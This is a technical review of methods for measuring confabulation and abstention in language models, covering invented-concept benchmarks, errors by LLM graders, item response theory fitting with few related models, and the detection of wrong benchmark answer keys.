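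Willingness to answer also depends on the prompt. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models that could choose "Unknown" did so on 85.1% of the questions where it was the right label, but also on 34.5% of those that had an answer. An estimate of η therefore describes a model under one prompt, and a tester who compares domains or versions has to keep the prompt fixed. Safety rules can also distort the estimate. The AA-Omniscience grader counts refusals and empty replies as not attempted, so a model that refuses some health questions for safety reasons would appear to be unsure of the answers.

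### Questions about things that don't exist

A tester can isolate the first step of the tree by asking about something invented. Any answer is then false, so the chance of confabulating equals the chance of answering, and the model's knowledge of the subject drops out of the formula.

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) built more than 62,000 made-up concepts from pieces of real ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry", for example. It discarded any concept that appeared in a very large collection of web pages, books and academic papers. Six small open models then answered questions about the rest. They treated a concept as real 16% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33% of the time when asked what it meant, which assumes that it exists. Averaged over all questions, the rates ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3 12B.

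Specialist training did not reliably reduce confabulation. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B confabulated in 47% of cases, compared with 90% for the general Gemma model of the same size. On invented legal terms, the legal model SaulLM 7B confabulated in 90% of cases, compared with 64% for a general Mistral model.

A low confabulation rate on invented concepts could mean that a model abstains a lot. Jung and Gonen found that the models with the lowest rates also tended to abstain more often on common, real concepts. A test made only of invented concepts can't detect this, so it also needs questions about real concepts.

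Deployers mostly care about real subjects, so the method is useful only if a model's behaviour on invented concepts predicts its behaviour on real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, dataset and question type, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare real concepts, but only at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. This supports using invented concepts as a stand-in for obscure ones. But *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, yet barely separated wrong answers from questions that have no answer. Recognising that it doesn't know a fact may therefore require a different kind of judgement from recognising that there is no fact to know, and a single η would not distinguish the two.

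The way testers invent the names also matters. Bang and colleagues made some by mixing words from the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and had language models make up others for businesses, events and products. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the first set as real and 19% of the second. The two sets differ in both subject and method, so the gap could reflect a weakness in biology and medicine or the way the names were invented. To compare domains, a tester would have to invent the names the same way in each.

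An abstention can still contain a confabulation. Jung and Gonen checked 64 replies that their grader had marked as abstentions and found that 17% contained false or invented claims about related matters. A model might say that it doesn't know a term and then misdescribe a similar one. If each reply gets only one grade, such a reply is counted as an abstention and the error isn't recorded.

### False according to the world or to the training data

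Bang and colleagues use "hallucination" more narrowly than most benchmarks do, only for output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text it was given. They call agreement with the outside world "factuality" and treat it separately. A model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training makes a factual error but does not hallucinate in this sense. They therefore classify TruthfulQA, which tests common human misconceptions, as a factuality benchmark.

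The distinction helps a developer choose a remedy. Training a model to abstain when it is uncertain can reduce hallucinations, but it adds no knowledge and won't stop the model from repeating a misconception it has learned well. Supplying reliable documents can correct the misconception. A wrong guess and a learned misconception look the same to a user, and both count as confabulations when the model states them as fact.

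The narrow definition is also hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues therefore write questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that every major model has trained on it. They count an abstention as a "false refusal", since the model should have known the answer, whereas AA-Omniscience treats it as neutral.

*HalluLens* also generates new questions for each evaluation, so that developers can't train models on the test. Scores vary little between sets, with an average standard deviation of about one percentage point over three runs. Fresh questions are a problem for item response theory, though, because if every model gets different ones, no column of the response matrix has more than one entry, and a tester can't estimate how hard any question is. The tester would have to generate one batch and keep it secret until enough models had answered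 it.

Robertson and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating difficulty from facts about the question. Their program picks random people, businesses, paintings and other entities from Wikidata, a public database, and asks for an overview of about 200 words that includes three particular facts. It scores the difficulty of each question as

difficulty = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Q − E)))

where E is how well known the entity is, judged from measures such as page views and links, Q is how hard models usually find facts of the kind requested, and α sets the steepness. The formula borrows the shape of the item response curve but has no term for the model's ability. Robertson and colleagues then multiply a model's accuracy by the difficulty of its questions relative to the average. This makes the same proportional adjustment for every model, whereas under an item response curve a harder set of questions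 can cost a middling model far more than a very strong one.

They score each reply out of three, with one point per fact, and give an abstention one point, so a model that always abstained would score about 33%. Six of the 25 models they tested scored less than that.

The more useful idea in *KGHaluBench* is to grade in two stages, first checking whether a reply describes the right entity and then checking the three facts. Among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of attempted answers failed the first check, compared with 12% for larger commercial models. The gap was smaller for individual facts, with error rates of about 52% and 27%. The stronger models usually describe the right entity but get some details wrong, and a reader is less likely to notice those errors.

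### What a domain label covers

Jackson and colleagues chose their six domains because language models are increasingly common in them, the work depends on precise facts, and together they account for 44% of US wages. These criteria make the results relevant to buyers, but they don't ensure that the questions in each domain test one kind of knowledge.

AA-Omniscience questions generally must not depend on the wording of a particular document, but law questions may, because lawyers need to know specific sections and provisions. Many software questions ask for an exact version number. A model with a poor memory for identifiers could therefore look weak in both law and software while understanding both well. To check for this, a tester could also label each question by type of answer, such as a name, date, quantity or identifier, and see whether the weakness remains among questions of the same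 type.

Filtering for difficulty also affects comparisons between domains. If the developers drop questions that most models answer correctly, they drop more from the subjects that models know best. A domain's average score then depends partly on how strictly they filtered its questions.

Narrower labels are more informative but leave fewer questions under each. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 3,000 questions in the revised AA-Omniscience, an average of 500 per domain or 71 per topic. For a model that gets about half of them right, the standard error is roughly 2 percentage points for a domain and 6 for a topic. If all 42 topics were tested at the usual 5% significance level, about two would appear significant by chance alone. The original benchmark's public sample has 600 questions, about 14 per topic, and Jackson and colleagues warn against using it for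 results by domain or topic.

*PhantomBench* contains invented terms as well as invented names of events, works and places. Of the terms, 82% come from medical sources and only 2% from law, so an average over all of them mostly reflects the medical ones. Jung and Gonen also provide smaller subsets for medicine and law, which are better for comparisons.

### Errors by the grader

A person can't grade thousands of answers for every new model, so all these benchmarks use a language model instead. How well the grader agrees with people depends heavily on the task.

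| Benchmark | What the grader decides | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *HalluLens*, short answers | Whether the model abstained | 96.7% |
| *HalluLens*, short answers | Whether the answer is false | 95.6% |
| *HalluLens*, long answers | Whether the source supports each claim | 76.8% |
| *KGHaluBench* | Whether the reply describes the right entity | 79.2% |
| *KGHaluBench* | Whether each fact is right | 87.7% |

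Even a grading error rate of 4% or 5% on short answers matters, and it matters more as models improve. Suppose a model answers 590 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 50 wrong and abstains on 360, much like Gemini 4 Carbon. A grader that misjudges 4% of the right answers and 4% of the wrong ones will mark about 24 right answers as wrong and 2 wrong answers as right. The confabulation count will then be 72 instead of 50, and a third of those 72 will be correct answers.

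The answer key can also be at fault. Bang and colleagues estimate that 2.8% of their automatically generated keys are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a valid answer may fail to match the key if the key doesn't list every acceptable form.

Some mistakes come from the grading instructions. Under the original AA-Omniscience prompt, the grader should accept "100.2 million" where the key is 100 million, but mark "28.1 million" as only partially correct where the key is 28. The prompt is stricter about identifiers. An answer of "1.5" for version 1.5.0 of a software library counts as incorrect, the same grade as a made-up version number. Such rules will tend to raise the recorded confabulation rate in software compared with subjects such as history.

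If a rule like this affects all models equally, it only makes the software questions look harder, and the fitted difficulty (b) can absorb the effect. Errors that depend on the model being graded are more dangerous. A model that habitually shortens version numbers would seem weak in software. One that surrounds its guesses with caveats might get credit for abstaining, especially in domains where it hedges most. Confusing wrong answers with abstentions is particularly harmful for the tree, because it changes the estimate of η as well as the count of confabulations. Overall agreement between graders and people would hide these swaps. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) counts them separately when it checks its graders against people, on 100 answers per grader.

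Changing the grader can also shift scores while the models stay the same. Jackson and colleagues first used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader, which matched human grading more closely than the three alternatives they tried. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini model with GPT-5.6 Luna and changed the graders of two other benchmarks at the same time. Most models' scores on the company's overall index changed by less than a point, and the largest change was 2.7 points. But that index combines several benchmarks, so a larger shift in one domain of AA-Omniscience could have gone unnoticed.

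To trust the results by domain, a tester should have people check the grading of a sample of answers from each domain and each model, and count separately the right answers marked wrong and the wrong answers confused with abstentions. If the grader's true error rate is 4%, a sample of 100 answers estimates it with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to catch a grader that fails badly in one subject, but not to find a small bias against one model.

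## Fitting the model when the test-takers are few and related

After the answers are graded, fitting an item response model takes six steps: build the response matrix, drop the items on which all models got the same grade, choose the form of the response curve, fix the scale, estimate the parameters, and check the predictions on answers left out of the fitting. Estimation is the hardest step because a typical study has thousands of questions but only about a hundred models, many of them related.

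### Building the matrix

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists dozens of public response matrices. They include LawBench, a set of Chinese legal tasks (51 models by 9,000 items), and AfriMedQA, a set of African medical questions (30 models by 6,910 items).

Some matrices have gaps. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that grows over time, has results for 72 models on 1,055 problems, but only 88.8% of the cells are filled because older models were tested on earlier, smaller sets. These gaps aren't random, since newer models tend to be stronger. The analyst should leave them blank, because entering them as failures would make the newest problems look harder than they are. An item response fit can put models on one scale even if they answered different items.

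Even a filled cell depends partly on chance. For *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera and colleagues collected one response per model and item, with the temperature set to zero. When they later repeated some of the questions, the models' results changed on a median of 2.8% of items on one benchmark and 25% on TruthfulQA, where the grader is sensitive to small changes in wording. A tester who can repeat each question could record the share of passes instead of a single pass or fail. In simulations with the same number of models, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that probabilities gave more precise estimates of the item parameters than ones and zeros.

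The next step is to drop every item that all models passed or all models failed. Such an item has no best-fitting difficulty b, because the fit keeps improving as b moves towards minus or plus infinity. Rivera and colleagues removed these items and those without valid scores, which left 5,067 of 5,255. Land and Bikel dropped 1,685 of 20,986 items (8%) because every generative model gave the same answer, and another 137 because the most common answer was invalid or tied.

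This filter drops items that every model gets wrong, because they don't show which model is weaker. A deployer looking for confabulations would still want to know about these items, so the tester should count them separately for each domain.

### Curves with one, three and four parameters

The simplest curve, the one-parameter or Rasch model, has only a difficulty for each item:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

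The two-parameter curve multiplies θ − b by the discrimination, a. The three-parameter curve adds a floor, c:

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The four-parameter curve also adds a ceiling, d:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak model passes. On a multiple-choice question with four options, blind guessing gives c = 0.25, though Land and Bikel note that c can be lower if a wrong option attracts the models. On a question that asks for a name or a date, the floor should be close to zero. A lenient grader can raise it, which is how Rivera and colleagues explain signs of a floor on HarmBench, where models write free text.

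The ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model passes. It falls below 1 if strong models occasionally slip, the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel use it to detect wrong keys. The table compares the four curves for an invented item, with a = 2, c = 0.25 and d = 0.95 where those parameters apply.

| Curve | Two units below b | At b | Two units above b |
|---|---|---|---|
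| One-parameter | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Two-parameter | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Three-parameter | 26% | 63% | 99% |
| Four-parameter | 26% | 60% | 94% |

The one-parameter curve makes the strongest assumption. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook, shows that under this curve the ratio between two models' odds of passing is the same on every item. If their abilities differ by 1, the stronger model's odds are 2.7 times the weaker one's on both law and medicine items. The analyst can then estimate a model's ability from the number of items it passed, regardless of which ones. A model that is weak in one topic violates this assumption, so the curve serves only as a baseline for a failure map.

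### Fixing the scale

The responses alone don't determine θ, a and b. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. They also stay the same if all abilities and difficulties are doubled and all discriminations are halved. Without further instructions, a program could return any of these equivalent solutions.

The usual convention of a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 removes the ambiguity. Rivera and colleagues impose it by assuming that abilities follow a standard normal distribution. Land and Bikel instead add a penalty to the quantity that their program minimizes:

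10 × (m² + (s − 1)²)

where m is the mean of the estimated abilities and s their standard deviation. The penalty is zero only when m = 0 and s = 1.

Differences in θ are meaningful, but its zero is a convention, as with degrees Celsius, so a model at θ = 2 is not twice as able as one at θ = 1. Both the zero and the unit depend on which models took the test. Adding twenty strong models raises the average, so every other model's θ falls even though its answers are the same. A shift in the zero does not affect a domain deviation, but a change of unit does. If a second study used models whose abilities were twice as spread out, a deviation of −0.68 would become −0.34. Deviations from separate fits are therefore comparable only after the analyst links the scales, for example through anchor items, which are assumed to work the same way in both fits.

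### Estimating abilities and items together

The most direct method searches for the abilities and item parameters that together make the observed answers most probable. But each additional model adds another ability parameter to estimate. *Item Parameter Estimation via JMLE*, a teaching module, explains that this biases the item parameters, especially discrimination.

Marginal maximum likelihood avoids the problem by averaging over the possible abilities instead of using a single value for each model. *Item Parameter Estimation via MMLE/EM* describes how the program alternates between two steps. It first uses provisional item parameters to work out how the test-takers are spread along the ability scale. It then uses that spread to re-estimate each item's parameters, and repeats both steps until the values settle. Rivera and colleagues use this method, then estimate each model's ability with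 the item parameters held fixed.

The averaging needs an assumed distribution of abilities, normally the standard normal. *RM handouts 3*, a set of course slides from the Vienna University of Economics and Business, warns that the estimates can be "grossly biased" if the assumption is wrong. It may well be wrong for a collection of language models, which can contain several clusters of similar models instead of the smooth spread of abilities found among exam candidates.

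Land and Bikel fit their model in two stages because fitting the full four-parameter model to their data involves about 80,000 parameters and many false optima. They first estimate abilities from 16,300 items on which stronger models tend to do better, with a single discrimination for each of 32 subsets, the floor set to chance and the ceiling set to 1. They then freeze the abilities and fit each item on its own. The second stage is therefore quick and stable, but any error in the frozen abilities carries over to every item.

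Software can also fail without warning. py-irt, a widely used Python library, relies on variational inference, a fast approximation to the full calculation. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard compared its results on 53 matrices with those of a direct search for the most probable parameter values. For the one-parameter model, the difficulties from the two methods had an average rank correlation of 0.93. For the two-parameter model, the discriminations correlated at only 0.13, because py-irt had driven them towards zero. For the three-parameter model, many discriminations were negative and even the difficulties no longer agreed (−0.06). They therefore kept py-irt only for the one-parameter model.

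### What a hundred models reveal about an item

Each item's parameters are estimated from one answer per model, however many items the benchmark has. Suppose 100 independent models, whose abilities are known exactly and follow a standard normal distribution, answer an item with discrimination a = 1 and difficulty b = 0. The standard error is then about 0.22 for the difficulty and 0.26 for the discrimination, so a 95% interval for the discrimination runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.5. With 2,000 exam candidates, the standard errors would be about 0.05 and 0.06. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* confirms in simulations with 100 or more test-takers that the uncertainty shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many models.

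Some items are much worse than this. Imagine that six models have abilities of −1.5, −0.9, −0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5, and that the top three pass an item while the bottom three fail it. The natural difficulty is 0. The probability that the curve assigns to this exact pattern depends on the discrimination:

| Discrimination (a) | Probability of the observed pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 28% |
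| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 99.5% |

When an item splits the models perfectly, a steeper curve always fits better, so the best estimate of the slope is infinite. In practice, the program stops at whatever value it has reached when it runs out of steps. A perfect split could mean that the item is excellent, but it can also happen by chance, especially when there are few models.

The usual remedy is a prior, which assigns low probability to extreme values before the data are considered. With a prior on a that has a median of 1 and rarely allows values above 3 (a log-normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale), the best estimate for the six-model item is about 1.1 instead of infinity. That estimate comes almost entirely from the prior, which is reasonable because six answers are very little evidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal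 Formalism* (2026) also uses priors for both items and models, because it has many more items than models.

Rivera and colleagues tested how much difference priors make. They split their models at random into two halves, fitted the two-parameter curve to each half, picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked the discrimination of the same items in the other. Without priors, these items kept 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench, averaged over ten splits. With priors, they kept 68% and 76%. Most of the top items' apparent discrimination without priors was therefore luck, and even with priors a quarter to a third of it disappeared in the other half.

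Dhar and colleagues ran a similar check on translated arithmetic problems, using priors and 51 models in each half. The two rankings of items by discrimination had an average correlation of 0.61, which they call strong agreement. This shows that the discrimination estimates are more than noise, but the correlation is too low to trust the estimate for any one item.

Errors in discrimination can produce false weaknesses on a failure map. If a poor fit gave the medical questions in the earlier example discriminations of 2 instead of 1, the expected score would rise from 73 to 88. A model that got 73 right would then appear to fall more than four standard errors short, even though it had no weakness.

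Random errors matter less for a domain than for a single item. If the errors are independent, an error of 0.22 in each item's difficulty shrinks to about 0.02 when averaged over 100 items. But the same models answer every item. If several of them were trained heavily on medicine, all the medical items will look too easy, and adding more items won't correct that.

### When richer curves don't help

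A curve with more parameters can always fit the training data at least as well, so a better fit alone doesn't justify the extra parameters. AIC and BIC score misfit and add a penalty for each parameter. With about 170 models, that penalty is 2 under AIC and about 5 under BIC. Analysts can also hold out some responses or models during fitting and test how well the curve predicts them. The table compares the results of three studies.

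| Study and criterion | One-parameter | Two-parameter | Three-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues: benchmarks with the best AIC, out of 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Rivera and colleagues: benchmarks with the best BIC, out of 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*: log-loss on hidden responses (lower is better) | 0.330 | 0.470 | 0.322 |
| Dhar and colleagues: rank correlation for held-out models, arithmetic | 0.972 | 0.953 | 0.951 |
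| Dhar and colleagues: rank correlation for held-out models, MMLU | 1.000 | 0.831 | 0.691 |

Rivera and colleagues chose the two-parameter curve, although the simpler one had a better BIC, because the fitted discriminations within each benchmark differ by about a factor of ten. Small samples exaggerate that spread, which weakens the argument, but likelihood-ratio tests also rejected equal discriminations on all eight benchmarks. The four-parameter curve was not the best choice on any benchmark. On several, it fitted the data worse than the three-parameter curve, which is impossible if the program has found the best values, because the three-parameter curve is the four-parameter curve with its ceiling set to 1.

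The same kind of failure probably explains the odd two-parameter result in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. Stewart, Botter and colleagues used py-irt to fit 81 models and 398 HarmBench items, starting each fit from 20 random points and keeping the one that fitted the training responses best. The two-parameter curve had a much higher log-loss than the one-parameter curve, meaning it gave less probability to what actually happened. Overfitting can't explain this, because the two-parameter curve also fitted the training responses worse. With the penalty removed from the published AIC, its misfit on those responses was about 24,050, compared with 16,200 for the one-parameter curve. The two-parameter curve can reproduce the one-parameter curve by giving every item the same discrimination, so the program must have missed the best solution. The collapse of discriminations that Dhar and colleagues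 found in py-irt is a likely cause. Stewart and colleagues' argument that HarmBench measures several abilities does not depend on the failed fit, because they used the three-parameter fit as their strongest single-ability model.

Dhar and colleagues also used each curve to pick the more informative half of the items, then checked whether accuracy on that half ranked new models as the full benchmark did. On MMLU, the three-parameter selection did no better than random halves, which reach about 0.70, even though the three-parameter curve had usually fitted the training data best. Picking items by information amplifies errors in estimated discrimination, because the information formula squares that parameter. A failure map uses every item, so it should be less affected, but the result is still a reason not to judge a curve by its fit to the training data.

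For a failure map, a two-parameter curve with priors is a reasonable default, with the floor fixed at chance for multiple-choice questions. The fourth parameter, the ceiling, is mainly useful for finding faulty items. In Land and Bikel's fit, the ceiling was above 0.999 for 12,357 of 19,164 items, so it made almost no difference for most questions. The analyst can repeat the analysis with the one-parameter curve. A weakness that appears under only one of the two curves depends on the estimated discriminations and needs more evidence.

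### Relatives among the models

The standard errors above assume that the models are independent once the analyst has allowed for their ability. Suppose instead that the 100 models form 20 families of five, and that relatives' results on an item still have a correlation of 0.5 after that allowance. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the equivalent number of independent models:

100 / (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 33

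The standard error of the difficulty then rises from 0.22 to 0.38, and that of the discrimination from 0.26 to 0.45. The program will still report the smaller figures, because its formula doesn't account for families.

A large family can also bias the map. Suppose 40 of the 100 models belong to one family that is one unit weaker in law than in other subjects, while the other 60 have no strength or weakness there. The fit will treat the average shortfall of 0.4 as extra difficulty in the law items. The family will seem only about 0.6 below its overall level in law, and every other model will seem to have a strength there of about 0.4. This error is as large as many of the deviations Land and Bikel report.

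Land and Bikel reduce the problem by choosing their 114 models so that no two have patterns of right and wrong answers with a correlation of 0.8 or more. This removes near-copies, but the highest remaining correlation is 0.78, and they accept that they have fewer than 114 independent models. Two unrelated models can also have a high correlation because both pass the easy items and fail the hard ones. Subtracting the curve's predictions from each model's answers and comparing what is left would be a better test of whether two models are related.

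Filtering also leaves fewer models, but the loss may be acceptable. Of the 100 items that Land and Bikel's indicator ranked as most likely to have wrong answer keys, 98% did have wrong keys when the indicator used all 114 models, 97% with 57 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. A panel of about 60 varied models was enough for that task. Nobody has run the same test for domain deviations, which are usually much smaller than the effect of a wrong key.

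Another approach is to group models by developer. In the data used by Rivera and colleagues, Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI and Google account for 88 of the 192 models, and Alibaba alone for 36. But models from different developers can share an ancestor. The list includes a DeepSeek model, an NVIDIA model and several Nous Research models that all derive from Meta's Llama. It also seems to include the same model twice, because two entries differed from each other on 8.0% to 9.4% of repeated items, less than either differed from itself. Grouping by developer would also miss similarities between models from different developers that learned from the same web pages or from each other's outputs.

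Stewart and colleagues warn that models from one developer are not independent examinees, and that this may have inflated the differences they found between OpenAI and Anthropic. They do not correct for it. One possible correction is to drop or resample whole families instead of single models and see how much the results change. With only a handful of large families, even this gives only a rough estimate.

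Held-out checks are also too optimistic when the models are related. Land and Bikel hid a random 10% of responses and predicted them with a log-loss of 0.271, compared with 0.339 when they used only each item's pass rate. That is a real improvement, but the training data often included a closely related model's answer to the same item. Rivera and colleagues and Dhar and colleagues split their models at random, which could also put related models on both sides of the split. To find out whether the parameters hold for a new model family, an analyst has to leave a whole family out of the fit.

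Items can be related as well. A model that has learned an outdated version of a statute will fail all ten questions about it, so those questions are not ten separate pieces of evidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* points out that items can be dependent in this way even if the model doesn't remember its earlier answers. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends checking whether pairs of items still correlate after controlling for ability.

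### Signs of a bad fit

- A richer curve fits the training responses worse than a simpler one that it contains.
- Parameters sit at their limits. In Land and Bikel's first stage, two of the 32 subset discriminations came out at 15, the highest value allowed.
- Most discriminations are close to zero or negative.
- Another random start, or another program, puts the items in a different order.
- The most discriminating items lose most of their discrimination when the analyst refits the curve on other models.
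- Predictions of hidden answers are hardly better than each item's pass rate.
- The misfit is concentrated in a few domains. In Land and Bikel's data, the fit was worst on the subsets with the most suspected labelling errors.

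## Finding faulty questions before blaming the models

Fitting an item response model assumes that the answer key is correct. One question in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, asks how many reports Vince staples between 8 a.m. and 11 p.m. at 30 every 15 minutes. The answer is 1,800, but the key says 360 because the question's author counted three hours instead of fifteen. According to *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, three of the larger Qwen3 models each answered 1,800 in all 20 attempts and got no credit, so each of their correct answers would count as a confabulation. A much smaller Qwen3 model answered 360 in 19 of 20 attempts.

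Errors like this cluster by subject, so they distort a failure map more than scattered errors would. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked 100 questions from each of the benchmark's 57 subjects and estimated that 6.5% of all MMLU questions contain errors. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions contained errors, and about 30 had the wrong answer marked as correct. GPT-4 Turbo scored 60% on the virology questions as published and 93% on those without errors.

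Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models most, because those models usually give the true answer. Suppose 20 of the 100 questions in a domain have wrong keys, and a fifth of the models pass each one, mostly weak models that guess. A one-parameter fit estimates that these questions are hard, with b at about 1.6, and predicts that a model with θ = 2 will pass 12 of them, but the model passes almost none. That shortfall alone is more than two standard errors, however hard the other 80 questions are, so the model appears to have a weakness in the domain.

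The errors also make models look overconfident. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang et al., 2026) corrected faulty questions and answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark that covers many subjects. On the corrected items, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. Models gained most in physics and in biology and medicine, and less in chemistry and computer science, so the faults had distorted comparisons between subjects. Some of the gain may be artificial because models' answers helped to identify and repair the faulty items, although experts made the final decisions.

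### Forcing the ceiling to 1 and to 0

Land and Bikel look for questions that models get wrong more often as their ability rises. They use the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks ask which of several replies is best, and three are multiple-choice tests of science and mathematics. After the filtering and first-stage fit from the previous section, 19,164 items remain and each model has a fixed ability. They then fit the four-parameter curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling d forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, and rank the items by how much better the curve fits with d at 0 than at 1.

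With d = 1, the curve can rise with ability or stay almost flat. With d = 0, it falls from the floor to zero, so the strongest models are the least likely to match the key. The indicator is

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, a measure of how probable the curve makes the observed answers. A positive Δℓ means that the falling curve fits better.

For example, suppose 20 of the 50 weaker models pass an item and none of the 50 stronger ones do. The falling curve can drop from 40% to zero halfway along the ability scale, which gives ℓ ≈ −0.34. The other curve fits best by staying flat at 20%, which gives ℓ ≈ −0.50. Δℓ is therefore about 0.16, and the item goes near the top of the list for review.

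Ranking items by their fitted ceiling, though simpler, wouldn't show which of the 151 items with a ceiling of almost exactly 0 to review first. The program can also return a poor solution. One item with a wrong answer key got a ceiling of 0.73, which looks fairly harmless, but its Δℓ was positive.

The table compares the indicator with other ways of ranking the same items. It shows the share of top-ranked items that have wrong answer keys, leaving out items whose answer is a matter of taste.

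| Items ranked by | Top 100 | Top 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Δℓ | 98% | 95% |
| Failures among the ten strongest models | 89% | 91.5% |
| A classifier trained on the four item parameters | 93% | 90% |
| Low ceiling in an ordinary four-parameter fit | 92% | 89.5% |
| Low correlation with scores on the rest of the subset | 98% | 88% |
| Failures among all models | 80% | 73.5% |
| Low discrimination in a two-parameter fit | 95% | 72.5% |

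Counting failures among the ten strongest models works nearly as well, so a tester can get most of the benefit without the two extra fits. Precision is lower further down the list. Δℓ was positive for 874 items, and 81% of these had a wrong key or were a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the other items.

GPT-5.4 produced most of the labels behind these figures. It read up to three strong models' arguments for the key and up to three for the main alternative, then labeled the key correct or wrong. Land and Bikel reviewed the highest-scoring items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes labeled a key correct when either answer was acceptable. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the precision in the top 100 at 98%. But if all strong models share a mistake, GPT-5.4 may share it too, and would then label a correct key as wrong.

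Land and Bikel found three main kinds of label error:

- **Mechanical rules for choosing the right answer.** In one set of chat questions, the supposedly better reply to a request for a recipe is a single sentence, and the supposedly worse one is a full recipe. The indicator flagged 32% of that set, compared with under 1% of the hardest mathematics questions.
- **Errors copied from an older benchmark.** Two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days, and the key says they eat 150 in total. The true answer, 240, is not among the options.
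- **Questions with no single best answer.** One question asks how viruses most commonly kill cells. The key is programmed cell death, but textbooks also support another option, bursting the cell.

They also inspected the 27 items that every generative model had failed, which the fit excludes. They judged the answer key wrong for 22 of these items and a matter of taste for the other five.

### Correlations between questions

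Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarizing a model by its average score. If that score captures everything the benchmark measures, models that pass one question should be more likely to pass any other. A question that correlates negatively with the rest is therefore suspect. They use three statistics:

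- The average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions. This treats each pass or fail as a continuous skill cut off at a threshold, and estimates how closely the skills behind two questions are related.
- The item scalability coefficient, which adds up a question's covariances with all the others and compares the total with what chance would produce.
- The item-total correlation, between the results on one question and the models' total scores.

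Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as faulty. All three found faulty questions faster than two simpler baselines, but they did not find the same questions, so a tester may want to use more than one.

Truong and colleagues then used the tetrachoric correlation to pick 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks for people to review. Two licensed medical professionals checked the medical questions, and a native speaker checked the Thai ones. In the benchmark with the highest rate, 84% of the 50 questions had a real fault. This is lower than Land and Bikel's 95%, but the two figures come from different benchmarks, and Land and Bikel used a model rather than people to judge the questions.

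Some faults were in the grading. One automatic grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". In a Thai exam, a scanning error had probably turned a seven into a three, which removed the correct option. In one medical question, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise.

The method worked better with more models from more developers, and Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. They also show that a question can correlate negatively with the rest because it requires a different skill, so a flagged question is not necessarily faulty. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) develops related statistics for questions that are bad for test-takers in general, and explicitly excludes those that give odd results for only one group.

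### When strong models share a misconception

Here is an invented question in the style of TruthfulQA: which part of the tongue detects sweetness? The answer key says "every part with taste buds", which is correct. A popular but false diagram places sweetness at the tip. The 50 weaker models guess, and 20 of them happen to choose the right option. The 50 stronger models have all learned the diagram and answer "the tip".

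The ones and zeros are the same as in the earlier example, so Δℓ is again 0.16, and the correlations with other questions would be the same too. No calculation on the response matrix alone can distinguish a wrong key, where the 50 strong models are right, from a correct key, where all 50 have confabulated, because the matrix records only whether each answer matched the key. Recording which option each model chose wouldn't help either, since the strong models agree on one option in both cases.

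Land and Bikel acknowledged the problem and found apparent cases in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and validated. Six of its 165 items had a positive Δℓ. Weaker models seemed to answer these six almost at random, while stronger ones converged on a plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel assumed that the answer keys were right, because only specialists could have checked them.

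Strong models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that, among 71 models, when two both missed an MMLU question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models improve, even within individual subject categories. However, the 60% figure is based on MMLU's own answer keys, so two models that both give the true answer to a question with a wrong key count as sharing an error. If a model misses 13% of MMLU and 6.5% of the questions are faulty, up to half of its apparent errors could come from faulty questions.

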